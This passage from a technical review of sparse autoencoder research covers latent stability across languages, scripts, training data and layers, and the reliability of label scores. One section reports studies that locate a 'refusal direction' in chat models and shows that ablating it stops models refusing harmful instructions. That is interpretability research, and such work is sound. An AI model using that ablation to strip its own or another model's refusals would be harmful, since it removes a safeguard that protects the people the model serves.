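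The overlap doesn't measure how strongly the shared latents fire, so it tests little more than configural invariance. Its size also depends on the model and dictionaries. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different set of dictionaries, the overlap between scripts was 0.48, although the general pattern was the same.

### The same sums in six languages

A latent that is active in two languages may still do different things in each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* by having five models solve school mathematics problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it got right in all six languages and trained TopK autoencoders with 128 active latents on its written solutions.

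Gemma 3 4B shared 87% to 96% of its active latents between two language versions of the same problem, depending on the layer. In the two Qwen 3 models, the overlap was 11% to 15% at the earliest layers tested and 51% to 62% at the last. It was 1% to 17% in Phi-3-mini and 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B.

In the null baseline, Gemma's solutions to different problems share about 90% of their latents, so most of the overlap has nothing to do with the particular problem. Gemma's figure is therefore not strong evidence that it reasons in the same way in every language. The low figures are hard to interpret too. Llama had only 60 usable problems, and its autoencoders trained on 0.8 million activations, compared with 5.4 million for the larger Qwen model, so its dictionaries may be worse.

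The team tested whether latents active in both languages had the same function in each by replacing their values in one language with those from the other and letting the model continue. In Gemma, the swap changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer, so the values were not interchangeable. Part of this effect may come from the solutions themselves, because each model wrote them separately in each language and their wording and steps could differ.

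The team also trained a second type of autoencoder, with an added reward for representing solutions to the same problem similarly. This made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer, but it reduced the disruption per swapped latent at only 39 of the 78 layers tested, and at none of Gemma's 16. An autoencoder can therefore give more similar readings across languages without its latents being more interchangeable.

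### The label is part of the instrument

Most people who use a public dictionary read the labels, not the decoder directions. A label such as "diseases" predicts that the latent will fire on texts about diseases, and the prediction can fail in three ways:

- The latent itself may respond differently to the new text. To test for this, researchers can compare its scores on the same content in two forms.
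- The label may be too broad. The latent has not changed, but it never detected everything the label covers. Researchers can find such labels by checking whether the concept is present in the texts on which the latent did and didn't fire.
- The score for the label may be unstable, so that a good label gets a bad score or the reverse. Repeating the scoring without changing the latent shows how much the score moves by itself.

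Karne's second Serbian study found failures of the first two kinds. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, were about content, such as "musical instruments". The miss rate is how often such a latent failed to fire on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
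|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly a selection effect, because the latents were chosen from those that fired on the sentence in both English and Russian. Karne therefore treats this gap as an upper bound. The gap between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. At layer 53, the latents failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin version (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), although the sentences differed only in script.

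The latents still mostly track the same content in Cyrillic. At layer 53, they fired on about 65% of the Cyrillic sentences and about 4% of unrelated ones. The miss rate depends only on whether a latent fired, so it can't show whether Cyrillic lowers the baseline or weakens the response. Comparing scores before the threshold is applied would distinguish the two.

Karne suggests that the model was trained on little Serbian text, especially in Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study did not measure the training data directly. The same pattern could appear if the model handled both scripts equally well but the autoencoder was trained on little Cyrillic. Only retraining the autoencoder on different text would distinguish the two explanations.

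The evidence about the labels is weaker than the evidence about the latents. The miss rate compares a latent's behaviour on the English and Russian versions of a sentence, so it doesn't measure whether the sentence contains the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses for this by hand. The label described the latent's top-activating texts at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. A latent labelled "mice" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, which is a real miss. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, so its label seems to have been wrong already.

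If 58% holds at layer 53, the latents missed a concept that was actually present in about 17% of the Serbian cases, instead of the 30% that the average of the two scripts suggests. The estimate is uncertain because Karne was the only judge and could see which script each latent had missed. The comparison between scripts doesn't depend on this estimate. Dropping the content-label requirement gave much the same ratio.

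### Missing texts that should fit

Latents can also miss suitable texts in ordinary English. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it, when those texts resemble ones that already do. They showed a language model 15 short texts that activated the latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. They left labels out of the prompt so that a bad label couldn't make a good latent look insensitive. When they tried adding automated labels, fewer of the new texts activated the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

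In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. If every latent had a sensitivity of 0.86, roughly the average for dictionaries of that size, only about ten would have fired on half or fewer by chance. A high label score therefore usually goes with good sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it.

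The new texts could have been poor imitations, so human judges rated 62 that had failed to activate their latent, without knowing which texts had activated it. They found 79% of these indistinguishable from the activating texts, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the latent.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. One possible reason is that large dictionaries contain more specialised latents. For example, a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra latent fires instead. These averages probably overrepresent common and simple latents, since the team had to exclude rare ones and those that needed a long context. In the million-latent dictionaries, they excluded 79% of latents.

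### How stable are the label scores?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much label scores change when researchers change the scoring procedure and keep the latents. They used four common scores. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the latent's value on each token. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the latent, and in fuzzing it judges whether the right tokens are marked. Purity measures whether the latent's highest values fall on texts that contain the labelled concept.

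The team reported the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

variation between latents / (variation between latents + variation within a latent)

A value of 1 means that every latent gets the same score each time. Values near zero, including slightly negative ones, mean that the scores don't reliably distinguish the latents at all. For Pythia 160M the results were:

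| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and detection scores change little when a label is reworded and the test texts stay the same, but they change a lot when new texts are drawn. Low reliability can partly mean that the latents all deserve similar scores, which leaves little variation between them to detect. But the rankings were also unstable. Under simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Choosing the most interpretable latents from a single draw is therefore partly random.

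Average scores were more stable than scores for single latents, but they are still a poor way to compare autoencoders, because choices in the scoring procedure together accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder did. This was true for all four scores and both models tested.

Averaging over several draws would help with detection. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of n draws has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single draw. With r = 0.18, it takes about 14 draws to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. For simulation and purity, r is around zero, so no number of draws would be enough.

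A label score that drops on a new kind of text is weak evidence that the latent has changed. On Pythia, the agreement in detection scores was 0.15 between collections and only 0.18 between random draws from the same collection, so changing the kind of text added hardly any disagreement. On the larger model, Apertus 8B, scores agreed better between collections (0.41) than between draws (0.07). Van der Ben and colleagues do point out that a latent may really be specific to one domain, such as computer code, and should then score differently elsewhere.

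## Do autoencoders trained on different data find the same features?

One would have to train a second autoencoder on different text to find out whether the first one's training text caused Karne's latents to miss concepts in Cyrillic. The text can differ in amount, sample or kind. Wang and colleagues, for example, could have used ten times as much of GPT-4o's pre-training text, another part of the same size, or chat logs. More text gives a better estimate of the same average loss, and another part changes only which text happens to be sampled. Chat logs change which concepts are common, so even an unlimited supply of them could produce a different dictionary.

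### How much text

Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, varying the amount of text. They used ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. All the text came from FineWeb, a public web collection. A full run used 500 million activations, and smaller runs kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the stream. The team matched the smaller ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries to the full ones. The middle columns give the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, with both cosines above 0.7. The last column gives the share whose encoder and decoder matched the same counterpart, with no threshold.

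| Model and type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | Same counterpart at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% | 84.7% |
| Pythia, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 79.9% |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 69.4% |

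Reconstruction got close to its final level much sooner. The team scored it on a scale where 100% means that the model predicts text as well as it does with its real activations, and 0% means that it predicts as badly as it does with all of them set to zero. One BatchTopK configuration on Gemma scored 97.9% with 5 million activations, 98.5% with 50 million and 98.7% with 500 million. The 5-million run's shortfall from 100% was about 60% larger than the 500-million run's, although their scores differed by only 0.8 points. The 50-million run was nearly as good as the full run by this measure, but most latents still failed the strict rule at that budget.

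Many latents had a recognisable counterpart that pointed in a somewhat different direction. For Qwen's BatchTopK dictionary at 50 million, 73% of latents had a match at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Even at 5 million, the average decoder cosine for Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary was 0.45, while random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would rarely have a match above 0.1.

To judge from these rates how much the amount of text matters, we would need to compare two 500-million-activation runs with different seeds, which Ghosh and colleagues did not do. If two such runs shared 30% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionaries did, 50 million activations would be practically enough for Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary. If they shared 80%, most of the reproducible latents would still be missing at 50 million. The identical latent numbers suggest that the runs Ghosh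 and colleagues did compare shared starting weights. If so, runs with unrelated starting weights would probably agree less.

The amount of training may have varied too. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed across budgets. Both can't be true with batches of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smallest runs stopped after 2,400 steps, they ended before the sparsity penalty was fully phased in, which was meant to take 5,000 steps. Their low match rates could then come from short training as much as from too little text. Training on the same 5 million activations a hundred times would help separate the two effects.

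### When more data should give the same dictionary

Ghosh and colleagues also proved a theorem about when the amount of data stops mattering. One autoencoder trains on a sample of activations and another on a fixed random fraction of that sample. As the sample grows, the two end up with the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, if four assumptions hold:

- Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and give each kind of activation the same weight.
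- As the samples grow, the average loss on each one approaches the average over all possible activations, for every dictionary at once.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All the best dictionaries have the same directions, and any dictionary with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

The proof is short. Let R be a dictionary's average loss over all possible activations and R* the lowest value it can take. Let a be the largest gap between the loss on the sample and R, and η the amount by which training misses the sample's minimum. Then for the trained dictionary

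R ≤ R* + 2a + η

The gap a appears twice because the sample can understate the trained dictionary's loss by a and overstate the best dictionary's loss by a. Suppose that any dictionary whose directions differ from the best ones by more than ε has a loss at least Δ above R*. Once 2a + η falls below Δ, the trained dictionary's directions are within ε of the best ones. The same holds for the other run, so the two trained dictionaries are within 2ε of each other.

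Two runs that weight activations differently, such as one trained on web pages and one on chat logs, approach different dictionaries, and more data only brings each run closer to its own. If the samples are too small or don't represent the population, a stays large and each dictionary fits peculiarities of its sample. If training stalls, η stays large and the result can depend on the starting weights. If several dictionaries are equally good, even two perfect runs can disagree, no matter how much data they use.

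The autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same data in the same order still learned different features. Differences in weighting or sampling can't explain that, so either training stalled or there was more than one good dictionary. More text wouldn't necessarily fix either problem. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the share of unstable latents levelled off.

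The theorem describes a limit and gives no rate, so it can't tell a researcher whether 50 million activations are enough.

### Choosing which activations to keep

Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. Given the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 and starting from 0, it picks 10 next, while a random draw would usually pick 1, 2 or 3. On Gemma, farthest-point sampling selected activations that were on average 29% longer than normal at a budget of 5 million and 19% longer at 50 million. Random selection left the average length unchanged. Farthest-point sampling therefore violates the theorem's assumption about equal weights, and the resulting dictionary may not approach the full dictionary.

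Training on diverse activations gave better automated labels than training on random ones in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. Some of this difference probably comes from sparsity. In Gemma's BatchTopK dictionaries with k = 80, about 80 latents fired per token after training on 5 million random activations, but only 51 after training on 5 million diverse ones. If BatchTopK learns its fixed threshold from activations with unusually large norms, that threshold is likely to be too high for ordinary ones. Having fewer active latents worsens reconstruction but tends to improve label scores. Across the full ReLU runs with 16,384 latents on Gemma, label scores rose from 0.71 to 0.85 as the number of active latents fell from 1,290 to 84. Isolating the effect of diversity would require comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity.

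A raised threshold is a failure of scalar invariance, and comparing directions would not detect it. Ghosh and colleagues matched only the randomly sampled dictionaries, so whether the directions also changed is unknown.

### Wikipedia and everything else

The best evidence about training on different kinds of text comes from an experiment in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. It used two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, which search engines can compare with the vector for a question, so each activation in this experiment represents a passage or a question, not a token.

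The team had 13 datasets, mostly of questions and answers, and trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five selections from them:

- all 13 datasets, about 90 million texts
- the six built from Wikipedia, 42 million
- six others not built from Wikipedia, 20 million
- a random six of those same 12, 37 million
- the remaining six, 25 million

Every autoencoder trained for a million steps, or about two billion activations counting repeats. Training on a smaller selection therefore repeated activations more often but took the same number of steps.

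Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7, depending on the pair of selections and the embedding model. Nearly all of these matches were unambiguous, since the range was still 25% to 57% after the team discarded every pair in which either latent had another possible partner. Matching latents by their values on the same texts instead gave 22% to 61%.

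As a baseline, the team matched principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. At most 15% matched between selections, and the median was 1%. The team concludes that similar data alone doesn't explain the autoencoders' agreement. But this baseline is weak, because when activations vary about equally along several directions, small changes in the data can rotate the principal components among them. The components can then fail to match even if the data hardly differs. A dictionary trained on an untrained embedding model's activations would be a better test.

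The random split is meant to control for the Wikipedia split. Any two groups of datasets differ somewhat, so only a larger drop in matches for the Wikipedia split than for the random one would show that the type of content matters. But the team assigned whole datasets to the random groups instead of dividing the texts within each dataset. One group got a set of 20 million automatically generated questions and answers, which made up more than half of its texts, and the other got all the web-based instruction data. The random groups therefore differ in content too, and a single division of 12 datasets could easily be lopsided. Dividing every dataset in half at random would isolate the effect of sampling.

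The experiment also lacks a second seed at the same dictionary size. For Gemini dictionaries trained on all the data, agreement between seeds was 91.8% with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. With 16,384 latents, it is probably between 54.5% and 87.0%. A cross-data rate of 59% could therefore be close to the agreement between seeds trained on the same data, while 26% is far enough below it to suggest that changing the text changed which latents appeared.

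Latents matched more often when their concepts were common in both selections. The team measured how often each latent was strongly active in each selection and took the lower of the two frequencies. For the Wikipedia and random splits, this number separated matched from unmatched latents with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93. This is consistent with the paper's theory, which predicts that a dictionary of limited size learns the most common features of its training text first. But frequent latents also match better between autoencoders trained on the same text with different seeds. A more specific test would take latents that are equally common in one selection and compare match rates between those that are common and those that are rare in the other.

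These results may not carry over to the dictionaries discussed so far. Latents for whole passages can represent topics, while many latents trained on single tokens detect pieces of words. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these word-piece latents were often unstable.

### Text written by the model itself

A researcher who doesn't know what a language model was trained on can't easily choose representative text for training an autoencoder. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed using text that the model generates itself. They prompted each model with only the marker that begins a document and collected roughly 100 million tokens for most models. They expected autoencoders to be less stable when trained on text unlike anything the language model had learned.

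Pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seed were compared by matching their decoder directions at a threshold of 0.7. This measures reliability on each kind of text, but doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on the model's own text contains the same latents as one trained on web pages.

The results partly supported the idea when the model's own text was compared with instruction data, which consists of tasks and answers that these models had not been trained to follow. On Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained with two different seeds shared 29% of latents when trained on the model's own text, and 13% to 22% when trained on three instruction collections. On Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% with the model's own text and also with two of the three collections.

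Web text was usually better than the model's own text. The Pile, listed in this table, is a large public collection that includes web pages, books and code.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

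If unfamiliar text were the main cause of instability, the first column should have the highest figures. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models have learned, while the text the models generate is too narrow. For example, only 0.4% of the tokens in Gemma's vocabulary appeared as the first token of a generated document. Each figure comes from one pair of seeds, so differences of a point or two could also be due to chance.

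The differences between models are much larger than those between texts. The low figures for the larger Llama models may partly reflect short training, since all the autoencoders were trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens and match rates rose with training data in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

Cho and colleagues report that generated text has some advantages on other measures. In five of seven models, autoencoders trained on it had fewer latents that fire often on random strings of tokens. Classifiers that read the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did best with generated text in 12 of 18 comparisons. It may still be a reasonable choice when suitable text is scarce, but the match rates are no reason to prefer it to web pages.

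### A missing refusal latent

These match rates are averages over thousands of latents. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, instead looked for one particular feature. Arditi and colleagues had found a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model stop refusing. Kissane and colleagues therefore knew before training any autoencoder that the direction affects the model, which is rare in this field.

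They trained two ReLU autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both datasets had the same chat formatting, and the training settings were identical.

The chat dictionary contained a latent that fired mainly at the end of harmful requests. It alone approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary combined. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to detect references to harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb". The team removed each latent's direction from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more than removing the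 refusal direction itself.

This was hard to detect from general quality scores. On chat text, the Pile dictionary reproduced 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. A researcher might have accepted that difference, then searched the Pile dictionary and concluded that the chatbot had no specific feature for refusing.

The team ran the same comparison on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chatbot's refusal direction better than one trained on the chatbot with the Pile, so for this feature the choice of text mattered more than the model version.

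The team trained only one autoencoder on each combination of model and text, so another seed might have produced a refusal latent from the Pile. The comparison also relies on a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several geometrically distinct directions related to refusal. Steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses, but the directions differ in how they make it refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. The Pile dictionary could therefore have missed the direction that Arditi and colleagues measured but captured another. The dictionary's poor steering result makes this less likely.

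### Why a rare concept gets no latent

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile dictionary lacked a refusal latent because harmful requests are rare in the Pile. A latent lowers the average loss by the amount it helps when it fires, multiplied by how often it fires. Suppose every latent helps equally when it fires, and the least useful one in a full dictionary fires on one token in 100,000. A latent for harmful requests that fires on one web token in a million would lower the average loss by only a tenth as much, so replacing the least useful latent with it would increase the loss. In chat logs, it might fire on one token in 10,000 and lower the average loss by ten times as much as the least useful latent.

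More web text wouldn't solve this. Going from 5 million to 500 million tokens would raise the number of examples from about 5 to about 500, which is enough to learn the direction more accurately. But the concept would still account for only one token in a million, so the latents would go to more common concepts instead. A larger dictionary would have room for it, and so would a dictionary of the same size trained on text with more harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues cite a report by Bricken and colleagues that adding text about biological weapons to the training mix produced more latents on that subject.

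A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. Kissane and colleagues trained both of their main dictionaries on the same layer of the same chatbot, and the refusal direction was present in that layer whichever text the autoencoder was trained on. A researcher who suspects that a dictionary has missed a concept can compare the model's average activations on inputs with and without that concept, as Arditi and colleagues did, or train a linear probe.

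The rarity of harmful requests is the most likely explanation for the refusal result, but it is unconfirmed because Kissane and colleagues did not count those requests in either dataset. A direct test would be to add harmful requests to the Pile in known proportions, train autoencoders with several seeds at each proportion, and record the proportion at which a refusal latent begins to appear reliably.

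## Is a feature at one layer the same feature at the next?

Kissane and colleagues could attribute the missing refusal latent to the autoencoder because both of their main dictionaries came from the same layer. The same inference doesn't hold for dictionaries from different layers, because each layer changes the activations. A latent with no counterpart one layer later may reflect a real change in what the model represents.

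When a feature at one layer has no match at the next, the activations may have changed, but so may the instrument, since the second dictionary comes from a separate training run and often has a different level of sparsity. Sterner's depression questionnaire raises the same difficulty when patients answer it before and after treatment, because both the patient and the way the items work may have changed. As with different kinds of text, training several dictionaries with different seeds at each layer helps to separate the two explanations, because only the amount by which the match rate between layers falls below the match rate between seeds could come from a change in the activations.

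### What the residual stream carries forward

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose the activation after layer 7 contains 2d, where d is a feature's direction. If layer 8 adds nothing along d, the activation after layer 8 still contains 2d, and a dictionary trained there can learn the same direction. It is therefore reasonable to compare directions between layers of the same model, but not between separately trained models with different internal axes.

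A layer can also change a feature's direction. If the direction is (1, 0) and the layer adds (−1, 1) whenever the feature is present, the new direction is (0, 1). The feature is present on the same tokens, but the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is zero.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average length of the activations also rises over the layers of a model. Each layer's input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so an unchanged contribution has less influence at later layers. For example, a contribution of length 2 is a fifth of an activation of length 10 but a twentieth of one of length 40. A threshold that suits one layer may therefore be wrong for another.

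Lawson and colleagues also found that activations at neighbouring layers are fairly similar, and more so in larger models. This similarity is an average over everything in the activation, so a rare feature could change completely without affecting it much.

### Matching latents by when they fire

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every latent with every latent one layer later, about 6 billion pairs in all. They used four measures:

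- the correlation between the two latents' values
- the Jaccard index, or how far their firing overlaps
- necessity, the share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires
- sufficiency, the share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires

A latent "passed through" if its values correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer. One latent for the word "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers.

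An experimenter set the threshold by looking at pairs of automated labels and adjusting the cutoff until the meanings seemed equivalent. The result is very strict. When Lim and colleagues compared different seeds at a single layer of Pythia 70M, stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90. More than half of those latents would have counted as disappearing under this threshold, although the model had not changed. Much of the turnover in GPT-2 could therefore be an artifact of how it was measured.

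Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's dictionary had simply missed the features that disappeared. They measured how much of that dictionary's reconstruction error lay along the old latent's direction. They saw no sign of the missing features there, and suggest that the features had split or merged. But the check wouldn't detect a feature that had moved to a new direction, or one that several latents in the next dictionary reconstructed together.

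Matching latents by when they fire also exposed some bad labels. One latent was labelled as being about padding and cushioning, and its near-perfect match one layer later as being about flat objects used for writing or gaming. The first latent actually fired on the words "pad" and "pads". Comparing labels alone would have wrongly suggested that the feature changed between the layers.

To test for causes, the team set earlier latents to zero and measured the change in later ones. The effect grew with each of the four measures, but the measures predicted it only weakly. Zeroing one latent at a time can miss a cause, because another earlier latent may be enough to keep the later one active.

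### Matching from the weights alone

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched latents without running any text through the model. They used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer, and looked for the one-to-one pairing that minimized the squared difference between the weights of paired latents.

Their main addition was to account for the growing activations. JumpReLU thresholds rise with the length of the activations, so the team multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's threshold θ. For directions a and b, the squared difference is then

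‖θ_a a − θ_b b‖² = θ_a² + θ_b² − 2 θ_a θ_b cos(a, b)

A one-to-one assignment uses every latent once, so the first two terms have the same total however the latents are paired. For the decoder, the method therefore maximises the sum of θ_a θ_b cos(a, b), which gives latents with high thresholds more weight in the assignment. The rescaled version produced better matches, as judged by a language model that compared the latents' labels.

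From layer 10 on, matched latents often had the same meaning, and the similarity lasted for about five layers. Before layer 10, hardly any pairs did. The team's main explanation is uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 2, 3 and 4 had 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token on average, and choosing dictionaries with more even sparsity improved the matching. Some of the apparent change between early layers therefore came from differences between the dictionaries. But the dictionaries for layers 5 to 9 all had between 68 and 73 active latents, so uneven sparsity can't explain the poor matches there. The team also suspects that early latents have several meanings, so the labels may account for some of the poor matches.

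In another test, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer of the model. They encoded the layer's input, swapped each latent for its match in the next dictionary, and decoded the result as the layer's output. Skipping a layer this way did little damage beyond layer 10. However, passing on the reconstructed input without matching did about as well, so the test mainly shows that a single later layer changes the activation only slightly.

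Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted two decoder directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3. They also compared the 50 main directions of each dictionary as a group, using a score where 1 means that the two groups span the same space.

| Step | GPT-2 small, latents without a match | GPT-2 small, group alignment | Gemma 2 2B, latents without a match | Gemma 2 2B, group alignment |
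|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 0.26 | 82.8% | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 0.95 | 51.9% | 0.36 |
| Later steps | 30–40% | above 0.9 | under 5% | about 0.5 |

Random groups of 50 directions would score about 0.22 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.13 in Gemma's 2,304, so alignment across the first step in GPT-2 is close to chance. After that step, the two measures give opposite rankings of the models' stability, so the alignment of the main directions is a poor guide to whether individual latents persist. A threshold of 0.3 is very loose, since it allows directions 73 degrees apart.

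Cho, Wu and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues studied the same GPT-2 dictionaries but found opposite patterns. Matching features by direction shows most of the change at the first step, while matching them by when they fire shows a lot of change everywhere, most of it in later layers. The thresholds differ too much to compare the percentages, but a difference in strictness alone wouldn't obviously reverse the order. One possible explanation is that the first layer moves many features to new directions without changing when they fire. The "panic" latent, for example, kept its firing pattern through that step.

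Persistence across layers isn't evidence that a feature is meaningful. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined models that process a cell's gene activity much as a language model processes text, and found that only 2–3% of latents had a match at the next layer. Among latents from layer 0, 59.6% of those that lasted three layers or fewer corresponded to known biology, compared with 3.7% of the few that lasted longer.

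### Tracing where a latent came from

A one-to-one assignment can't represent a feature that splits in two or one that a layer has just created. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They took a latent in the residual stream after a layer and found its highest decoder cosine similarity with the latents of three other dictionaries: those for the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output.

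| Cosine with the earlier residual stream | Cosine with attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine doesn't explain the feature |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph that traces a latent back through the model. On Gemma 2 2B, the pattern was unsettled up to about layer 5. From there until about layer 18, the MLPs supplied many new features. After that, most latents seemed to come from the previous layer's residual stream.

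The team tested the links by removing a latent's supposed source from the activations and checking whether the latent still fired. Removing the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity stopped the latent from firing much more often than removing one of the five nearest at random, so cosine similarity does carry causal information.

But some of this success follows from how the residual stream works. Suppose the source has a value of 4 and a cosine of 0.9 with the later latent, whose encoder and decoder point the same way. If the layer's own updates stay the same, removing the source lowers the later latent's score by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The test confirms that the residual stream carried the direction forward. A causal link between latents with very different directions would be harder to explain this way.

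Laptev and colleagues also used whole flow graphs to steer the model. To stop it from writing about physics, they weakened related latents at several layers, which worked better than weakening only the initial set. This improvement isn't evidence that the latents in a graph are one feature, because weakening ten different physics features would also reduce talk of physics.

### Causes that cosine misses

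Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for exactly those harder links. They searched for triples in which an earlier residual latent s and an MLP latent u together predict a later residual latent t. They scored each triple by

(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / sd(t)

where E[t | s, u] is the average value of t on tokens where both s and u fire, and sd(t) is its standard deviation. If t averages 2.0 when both fire, 0.5 when s fires, 0.7 when u fires and 0.1 overall, the top line is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.9. A positive score means that the combination predicts more than the two separate effects would.

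They then removed u's contribution from the MLP output on tokens where both s and u fired. They counted an effect as strong if the average value of t changed by at least two standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia 160M, the effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 triples (14.5%). In 88.0% of these, t had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both s and u, and in 62.1% both similarities were below 0.4.

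A high cosine was still informative, since 70.2% of the triples in which u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect. But these made up only 6% of all triples with a strong effect, so a researcher who relied on a high cosine would usually be right but would miss nearly all the real causes.

The result was weaker on Gemma 3 4B, where the team tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%.

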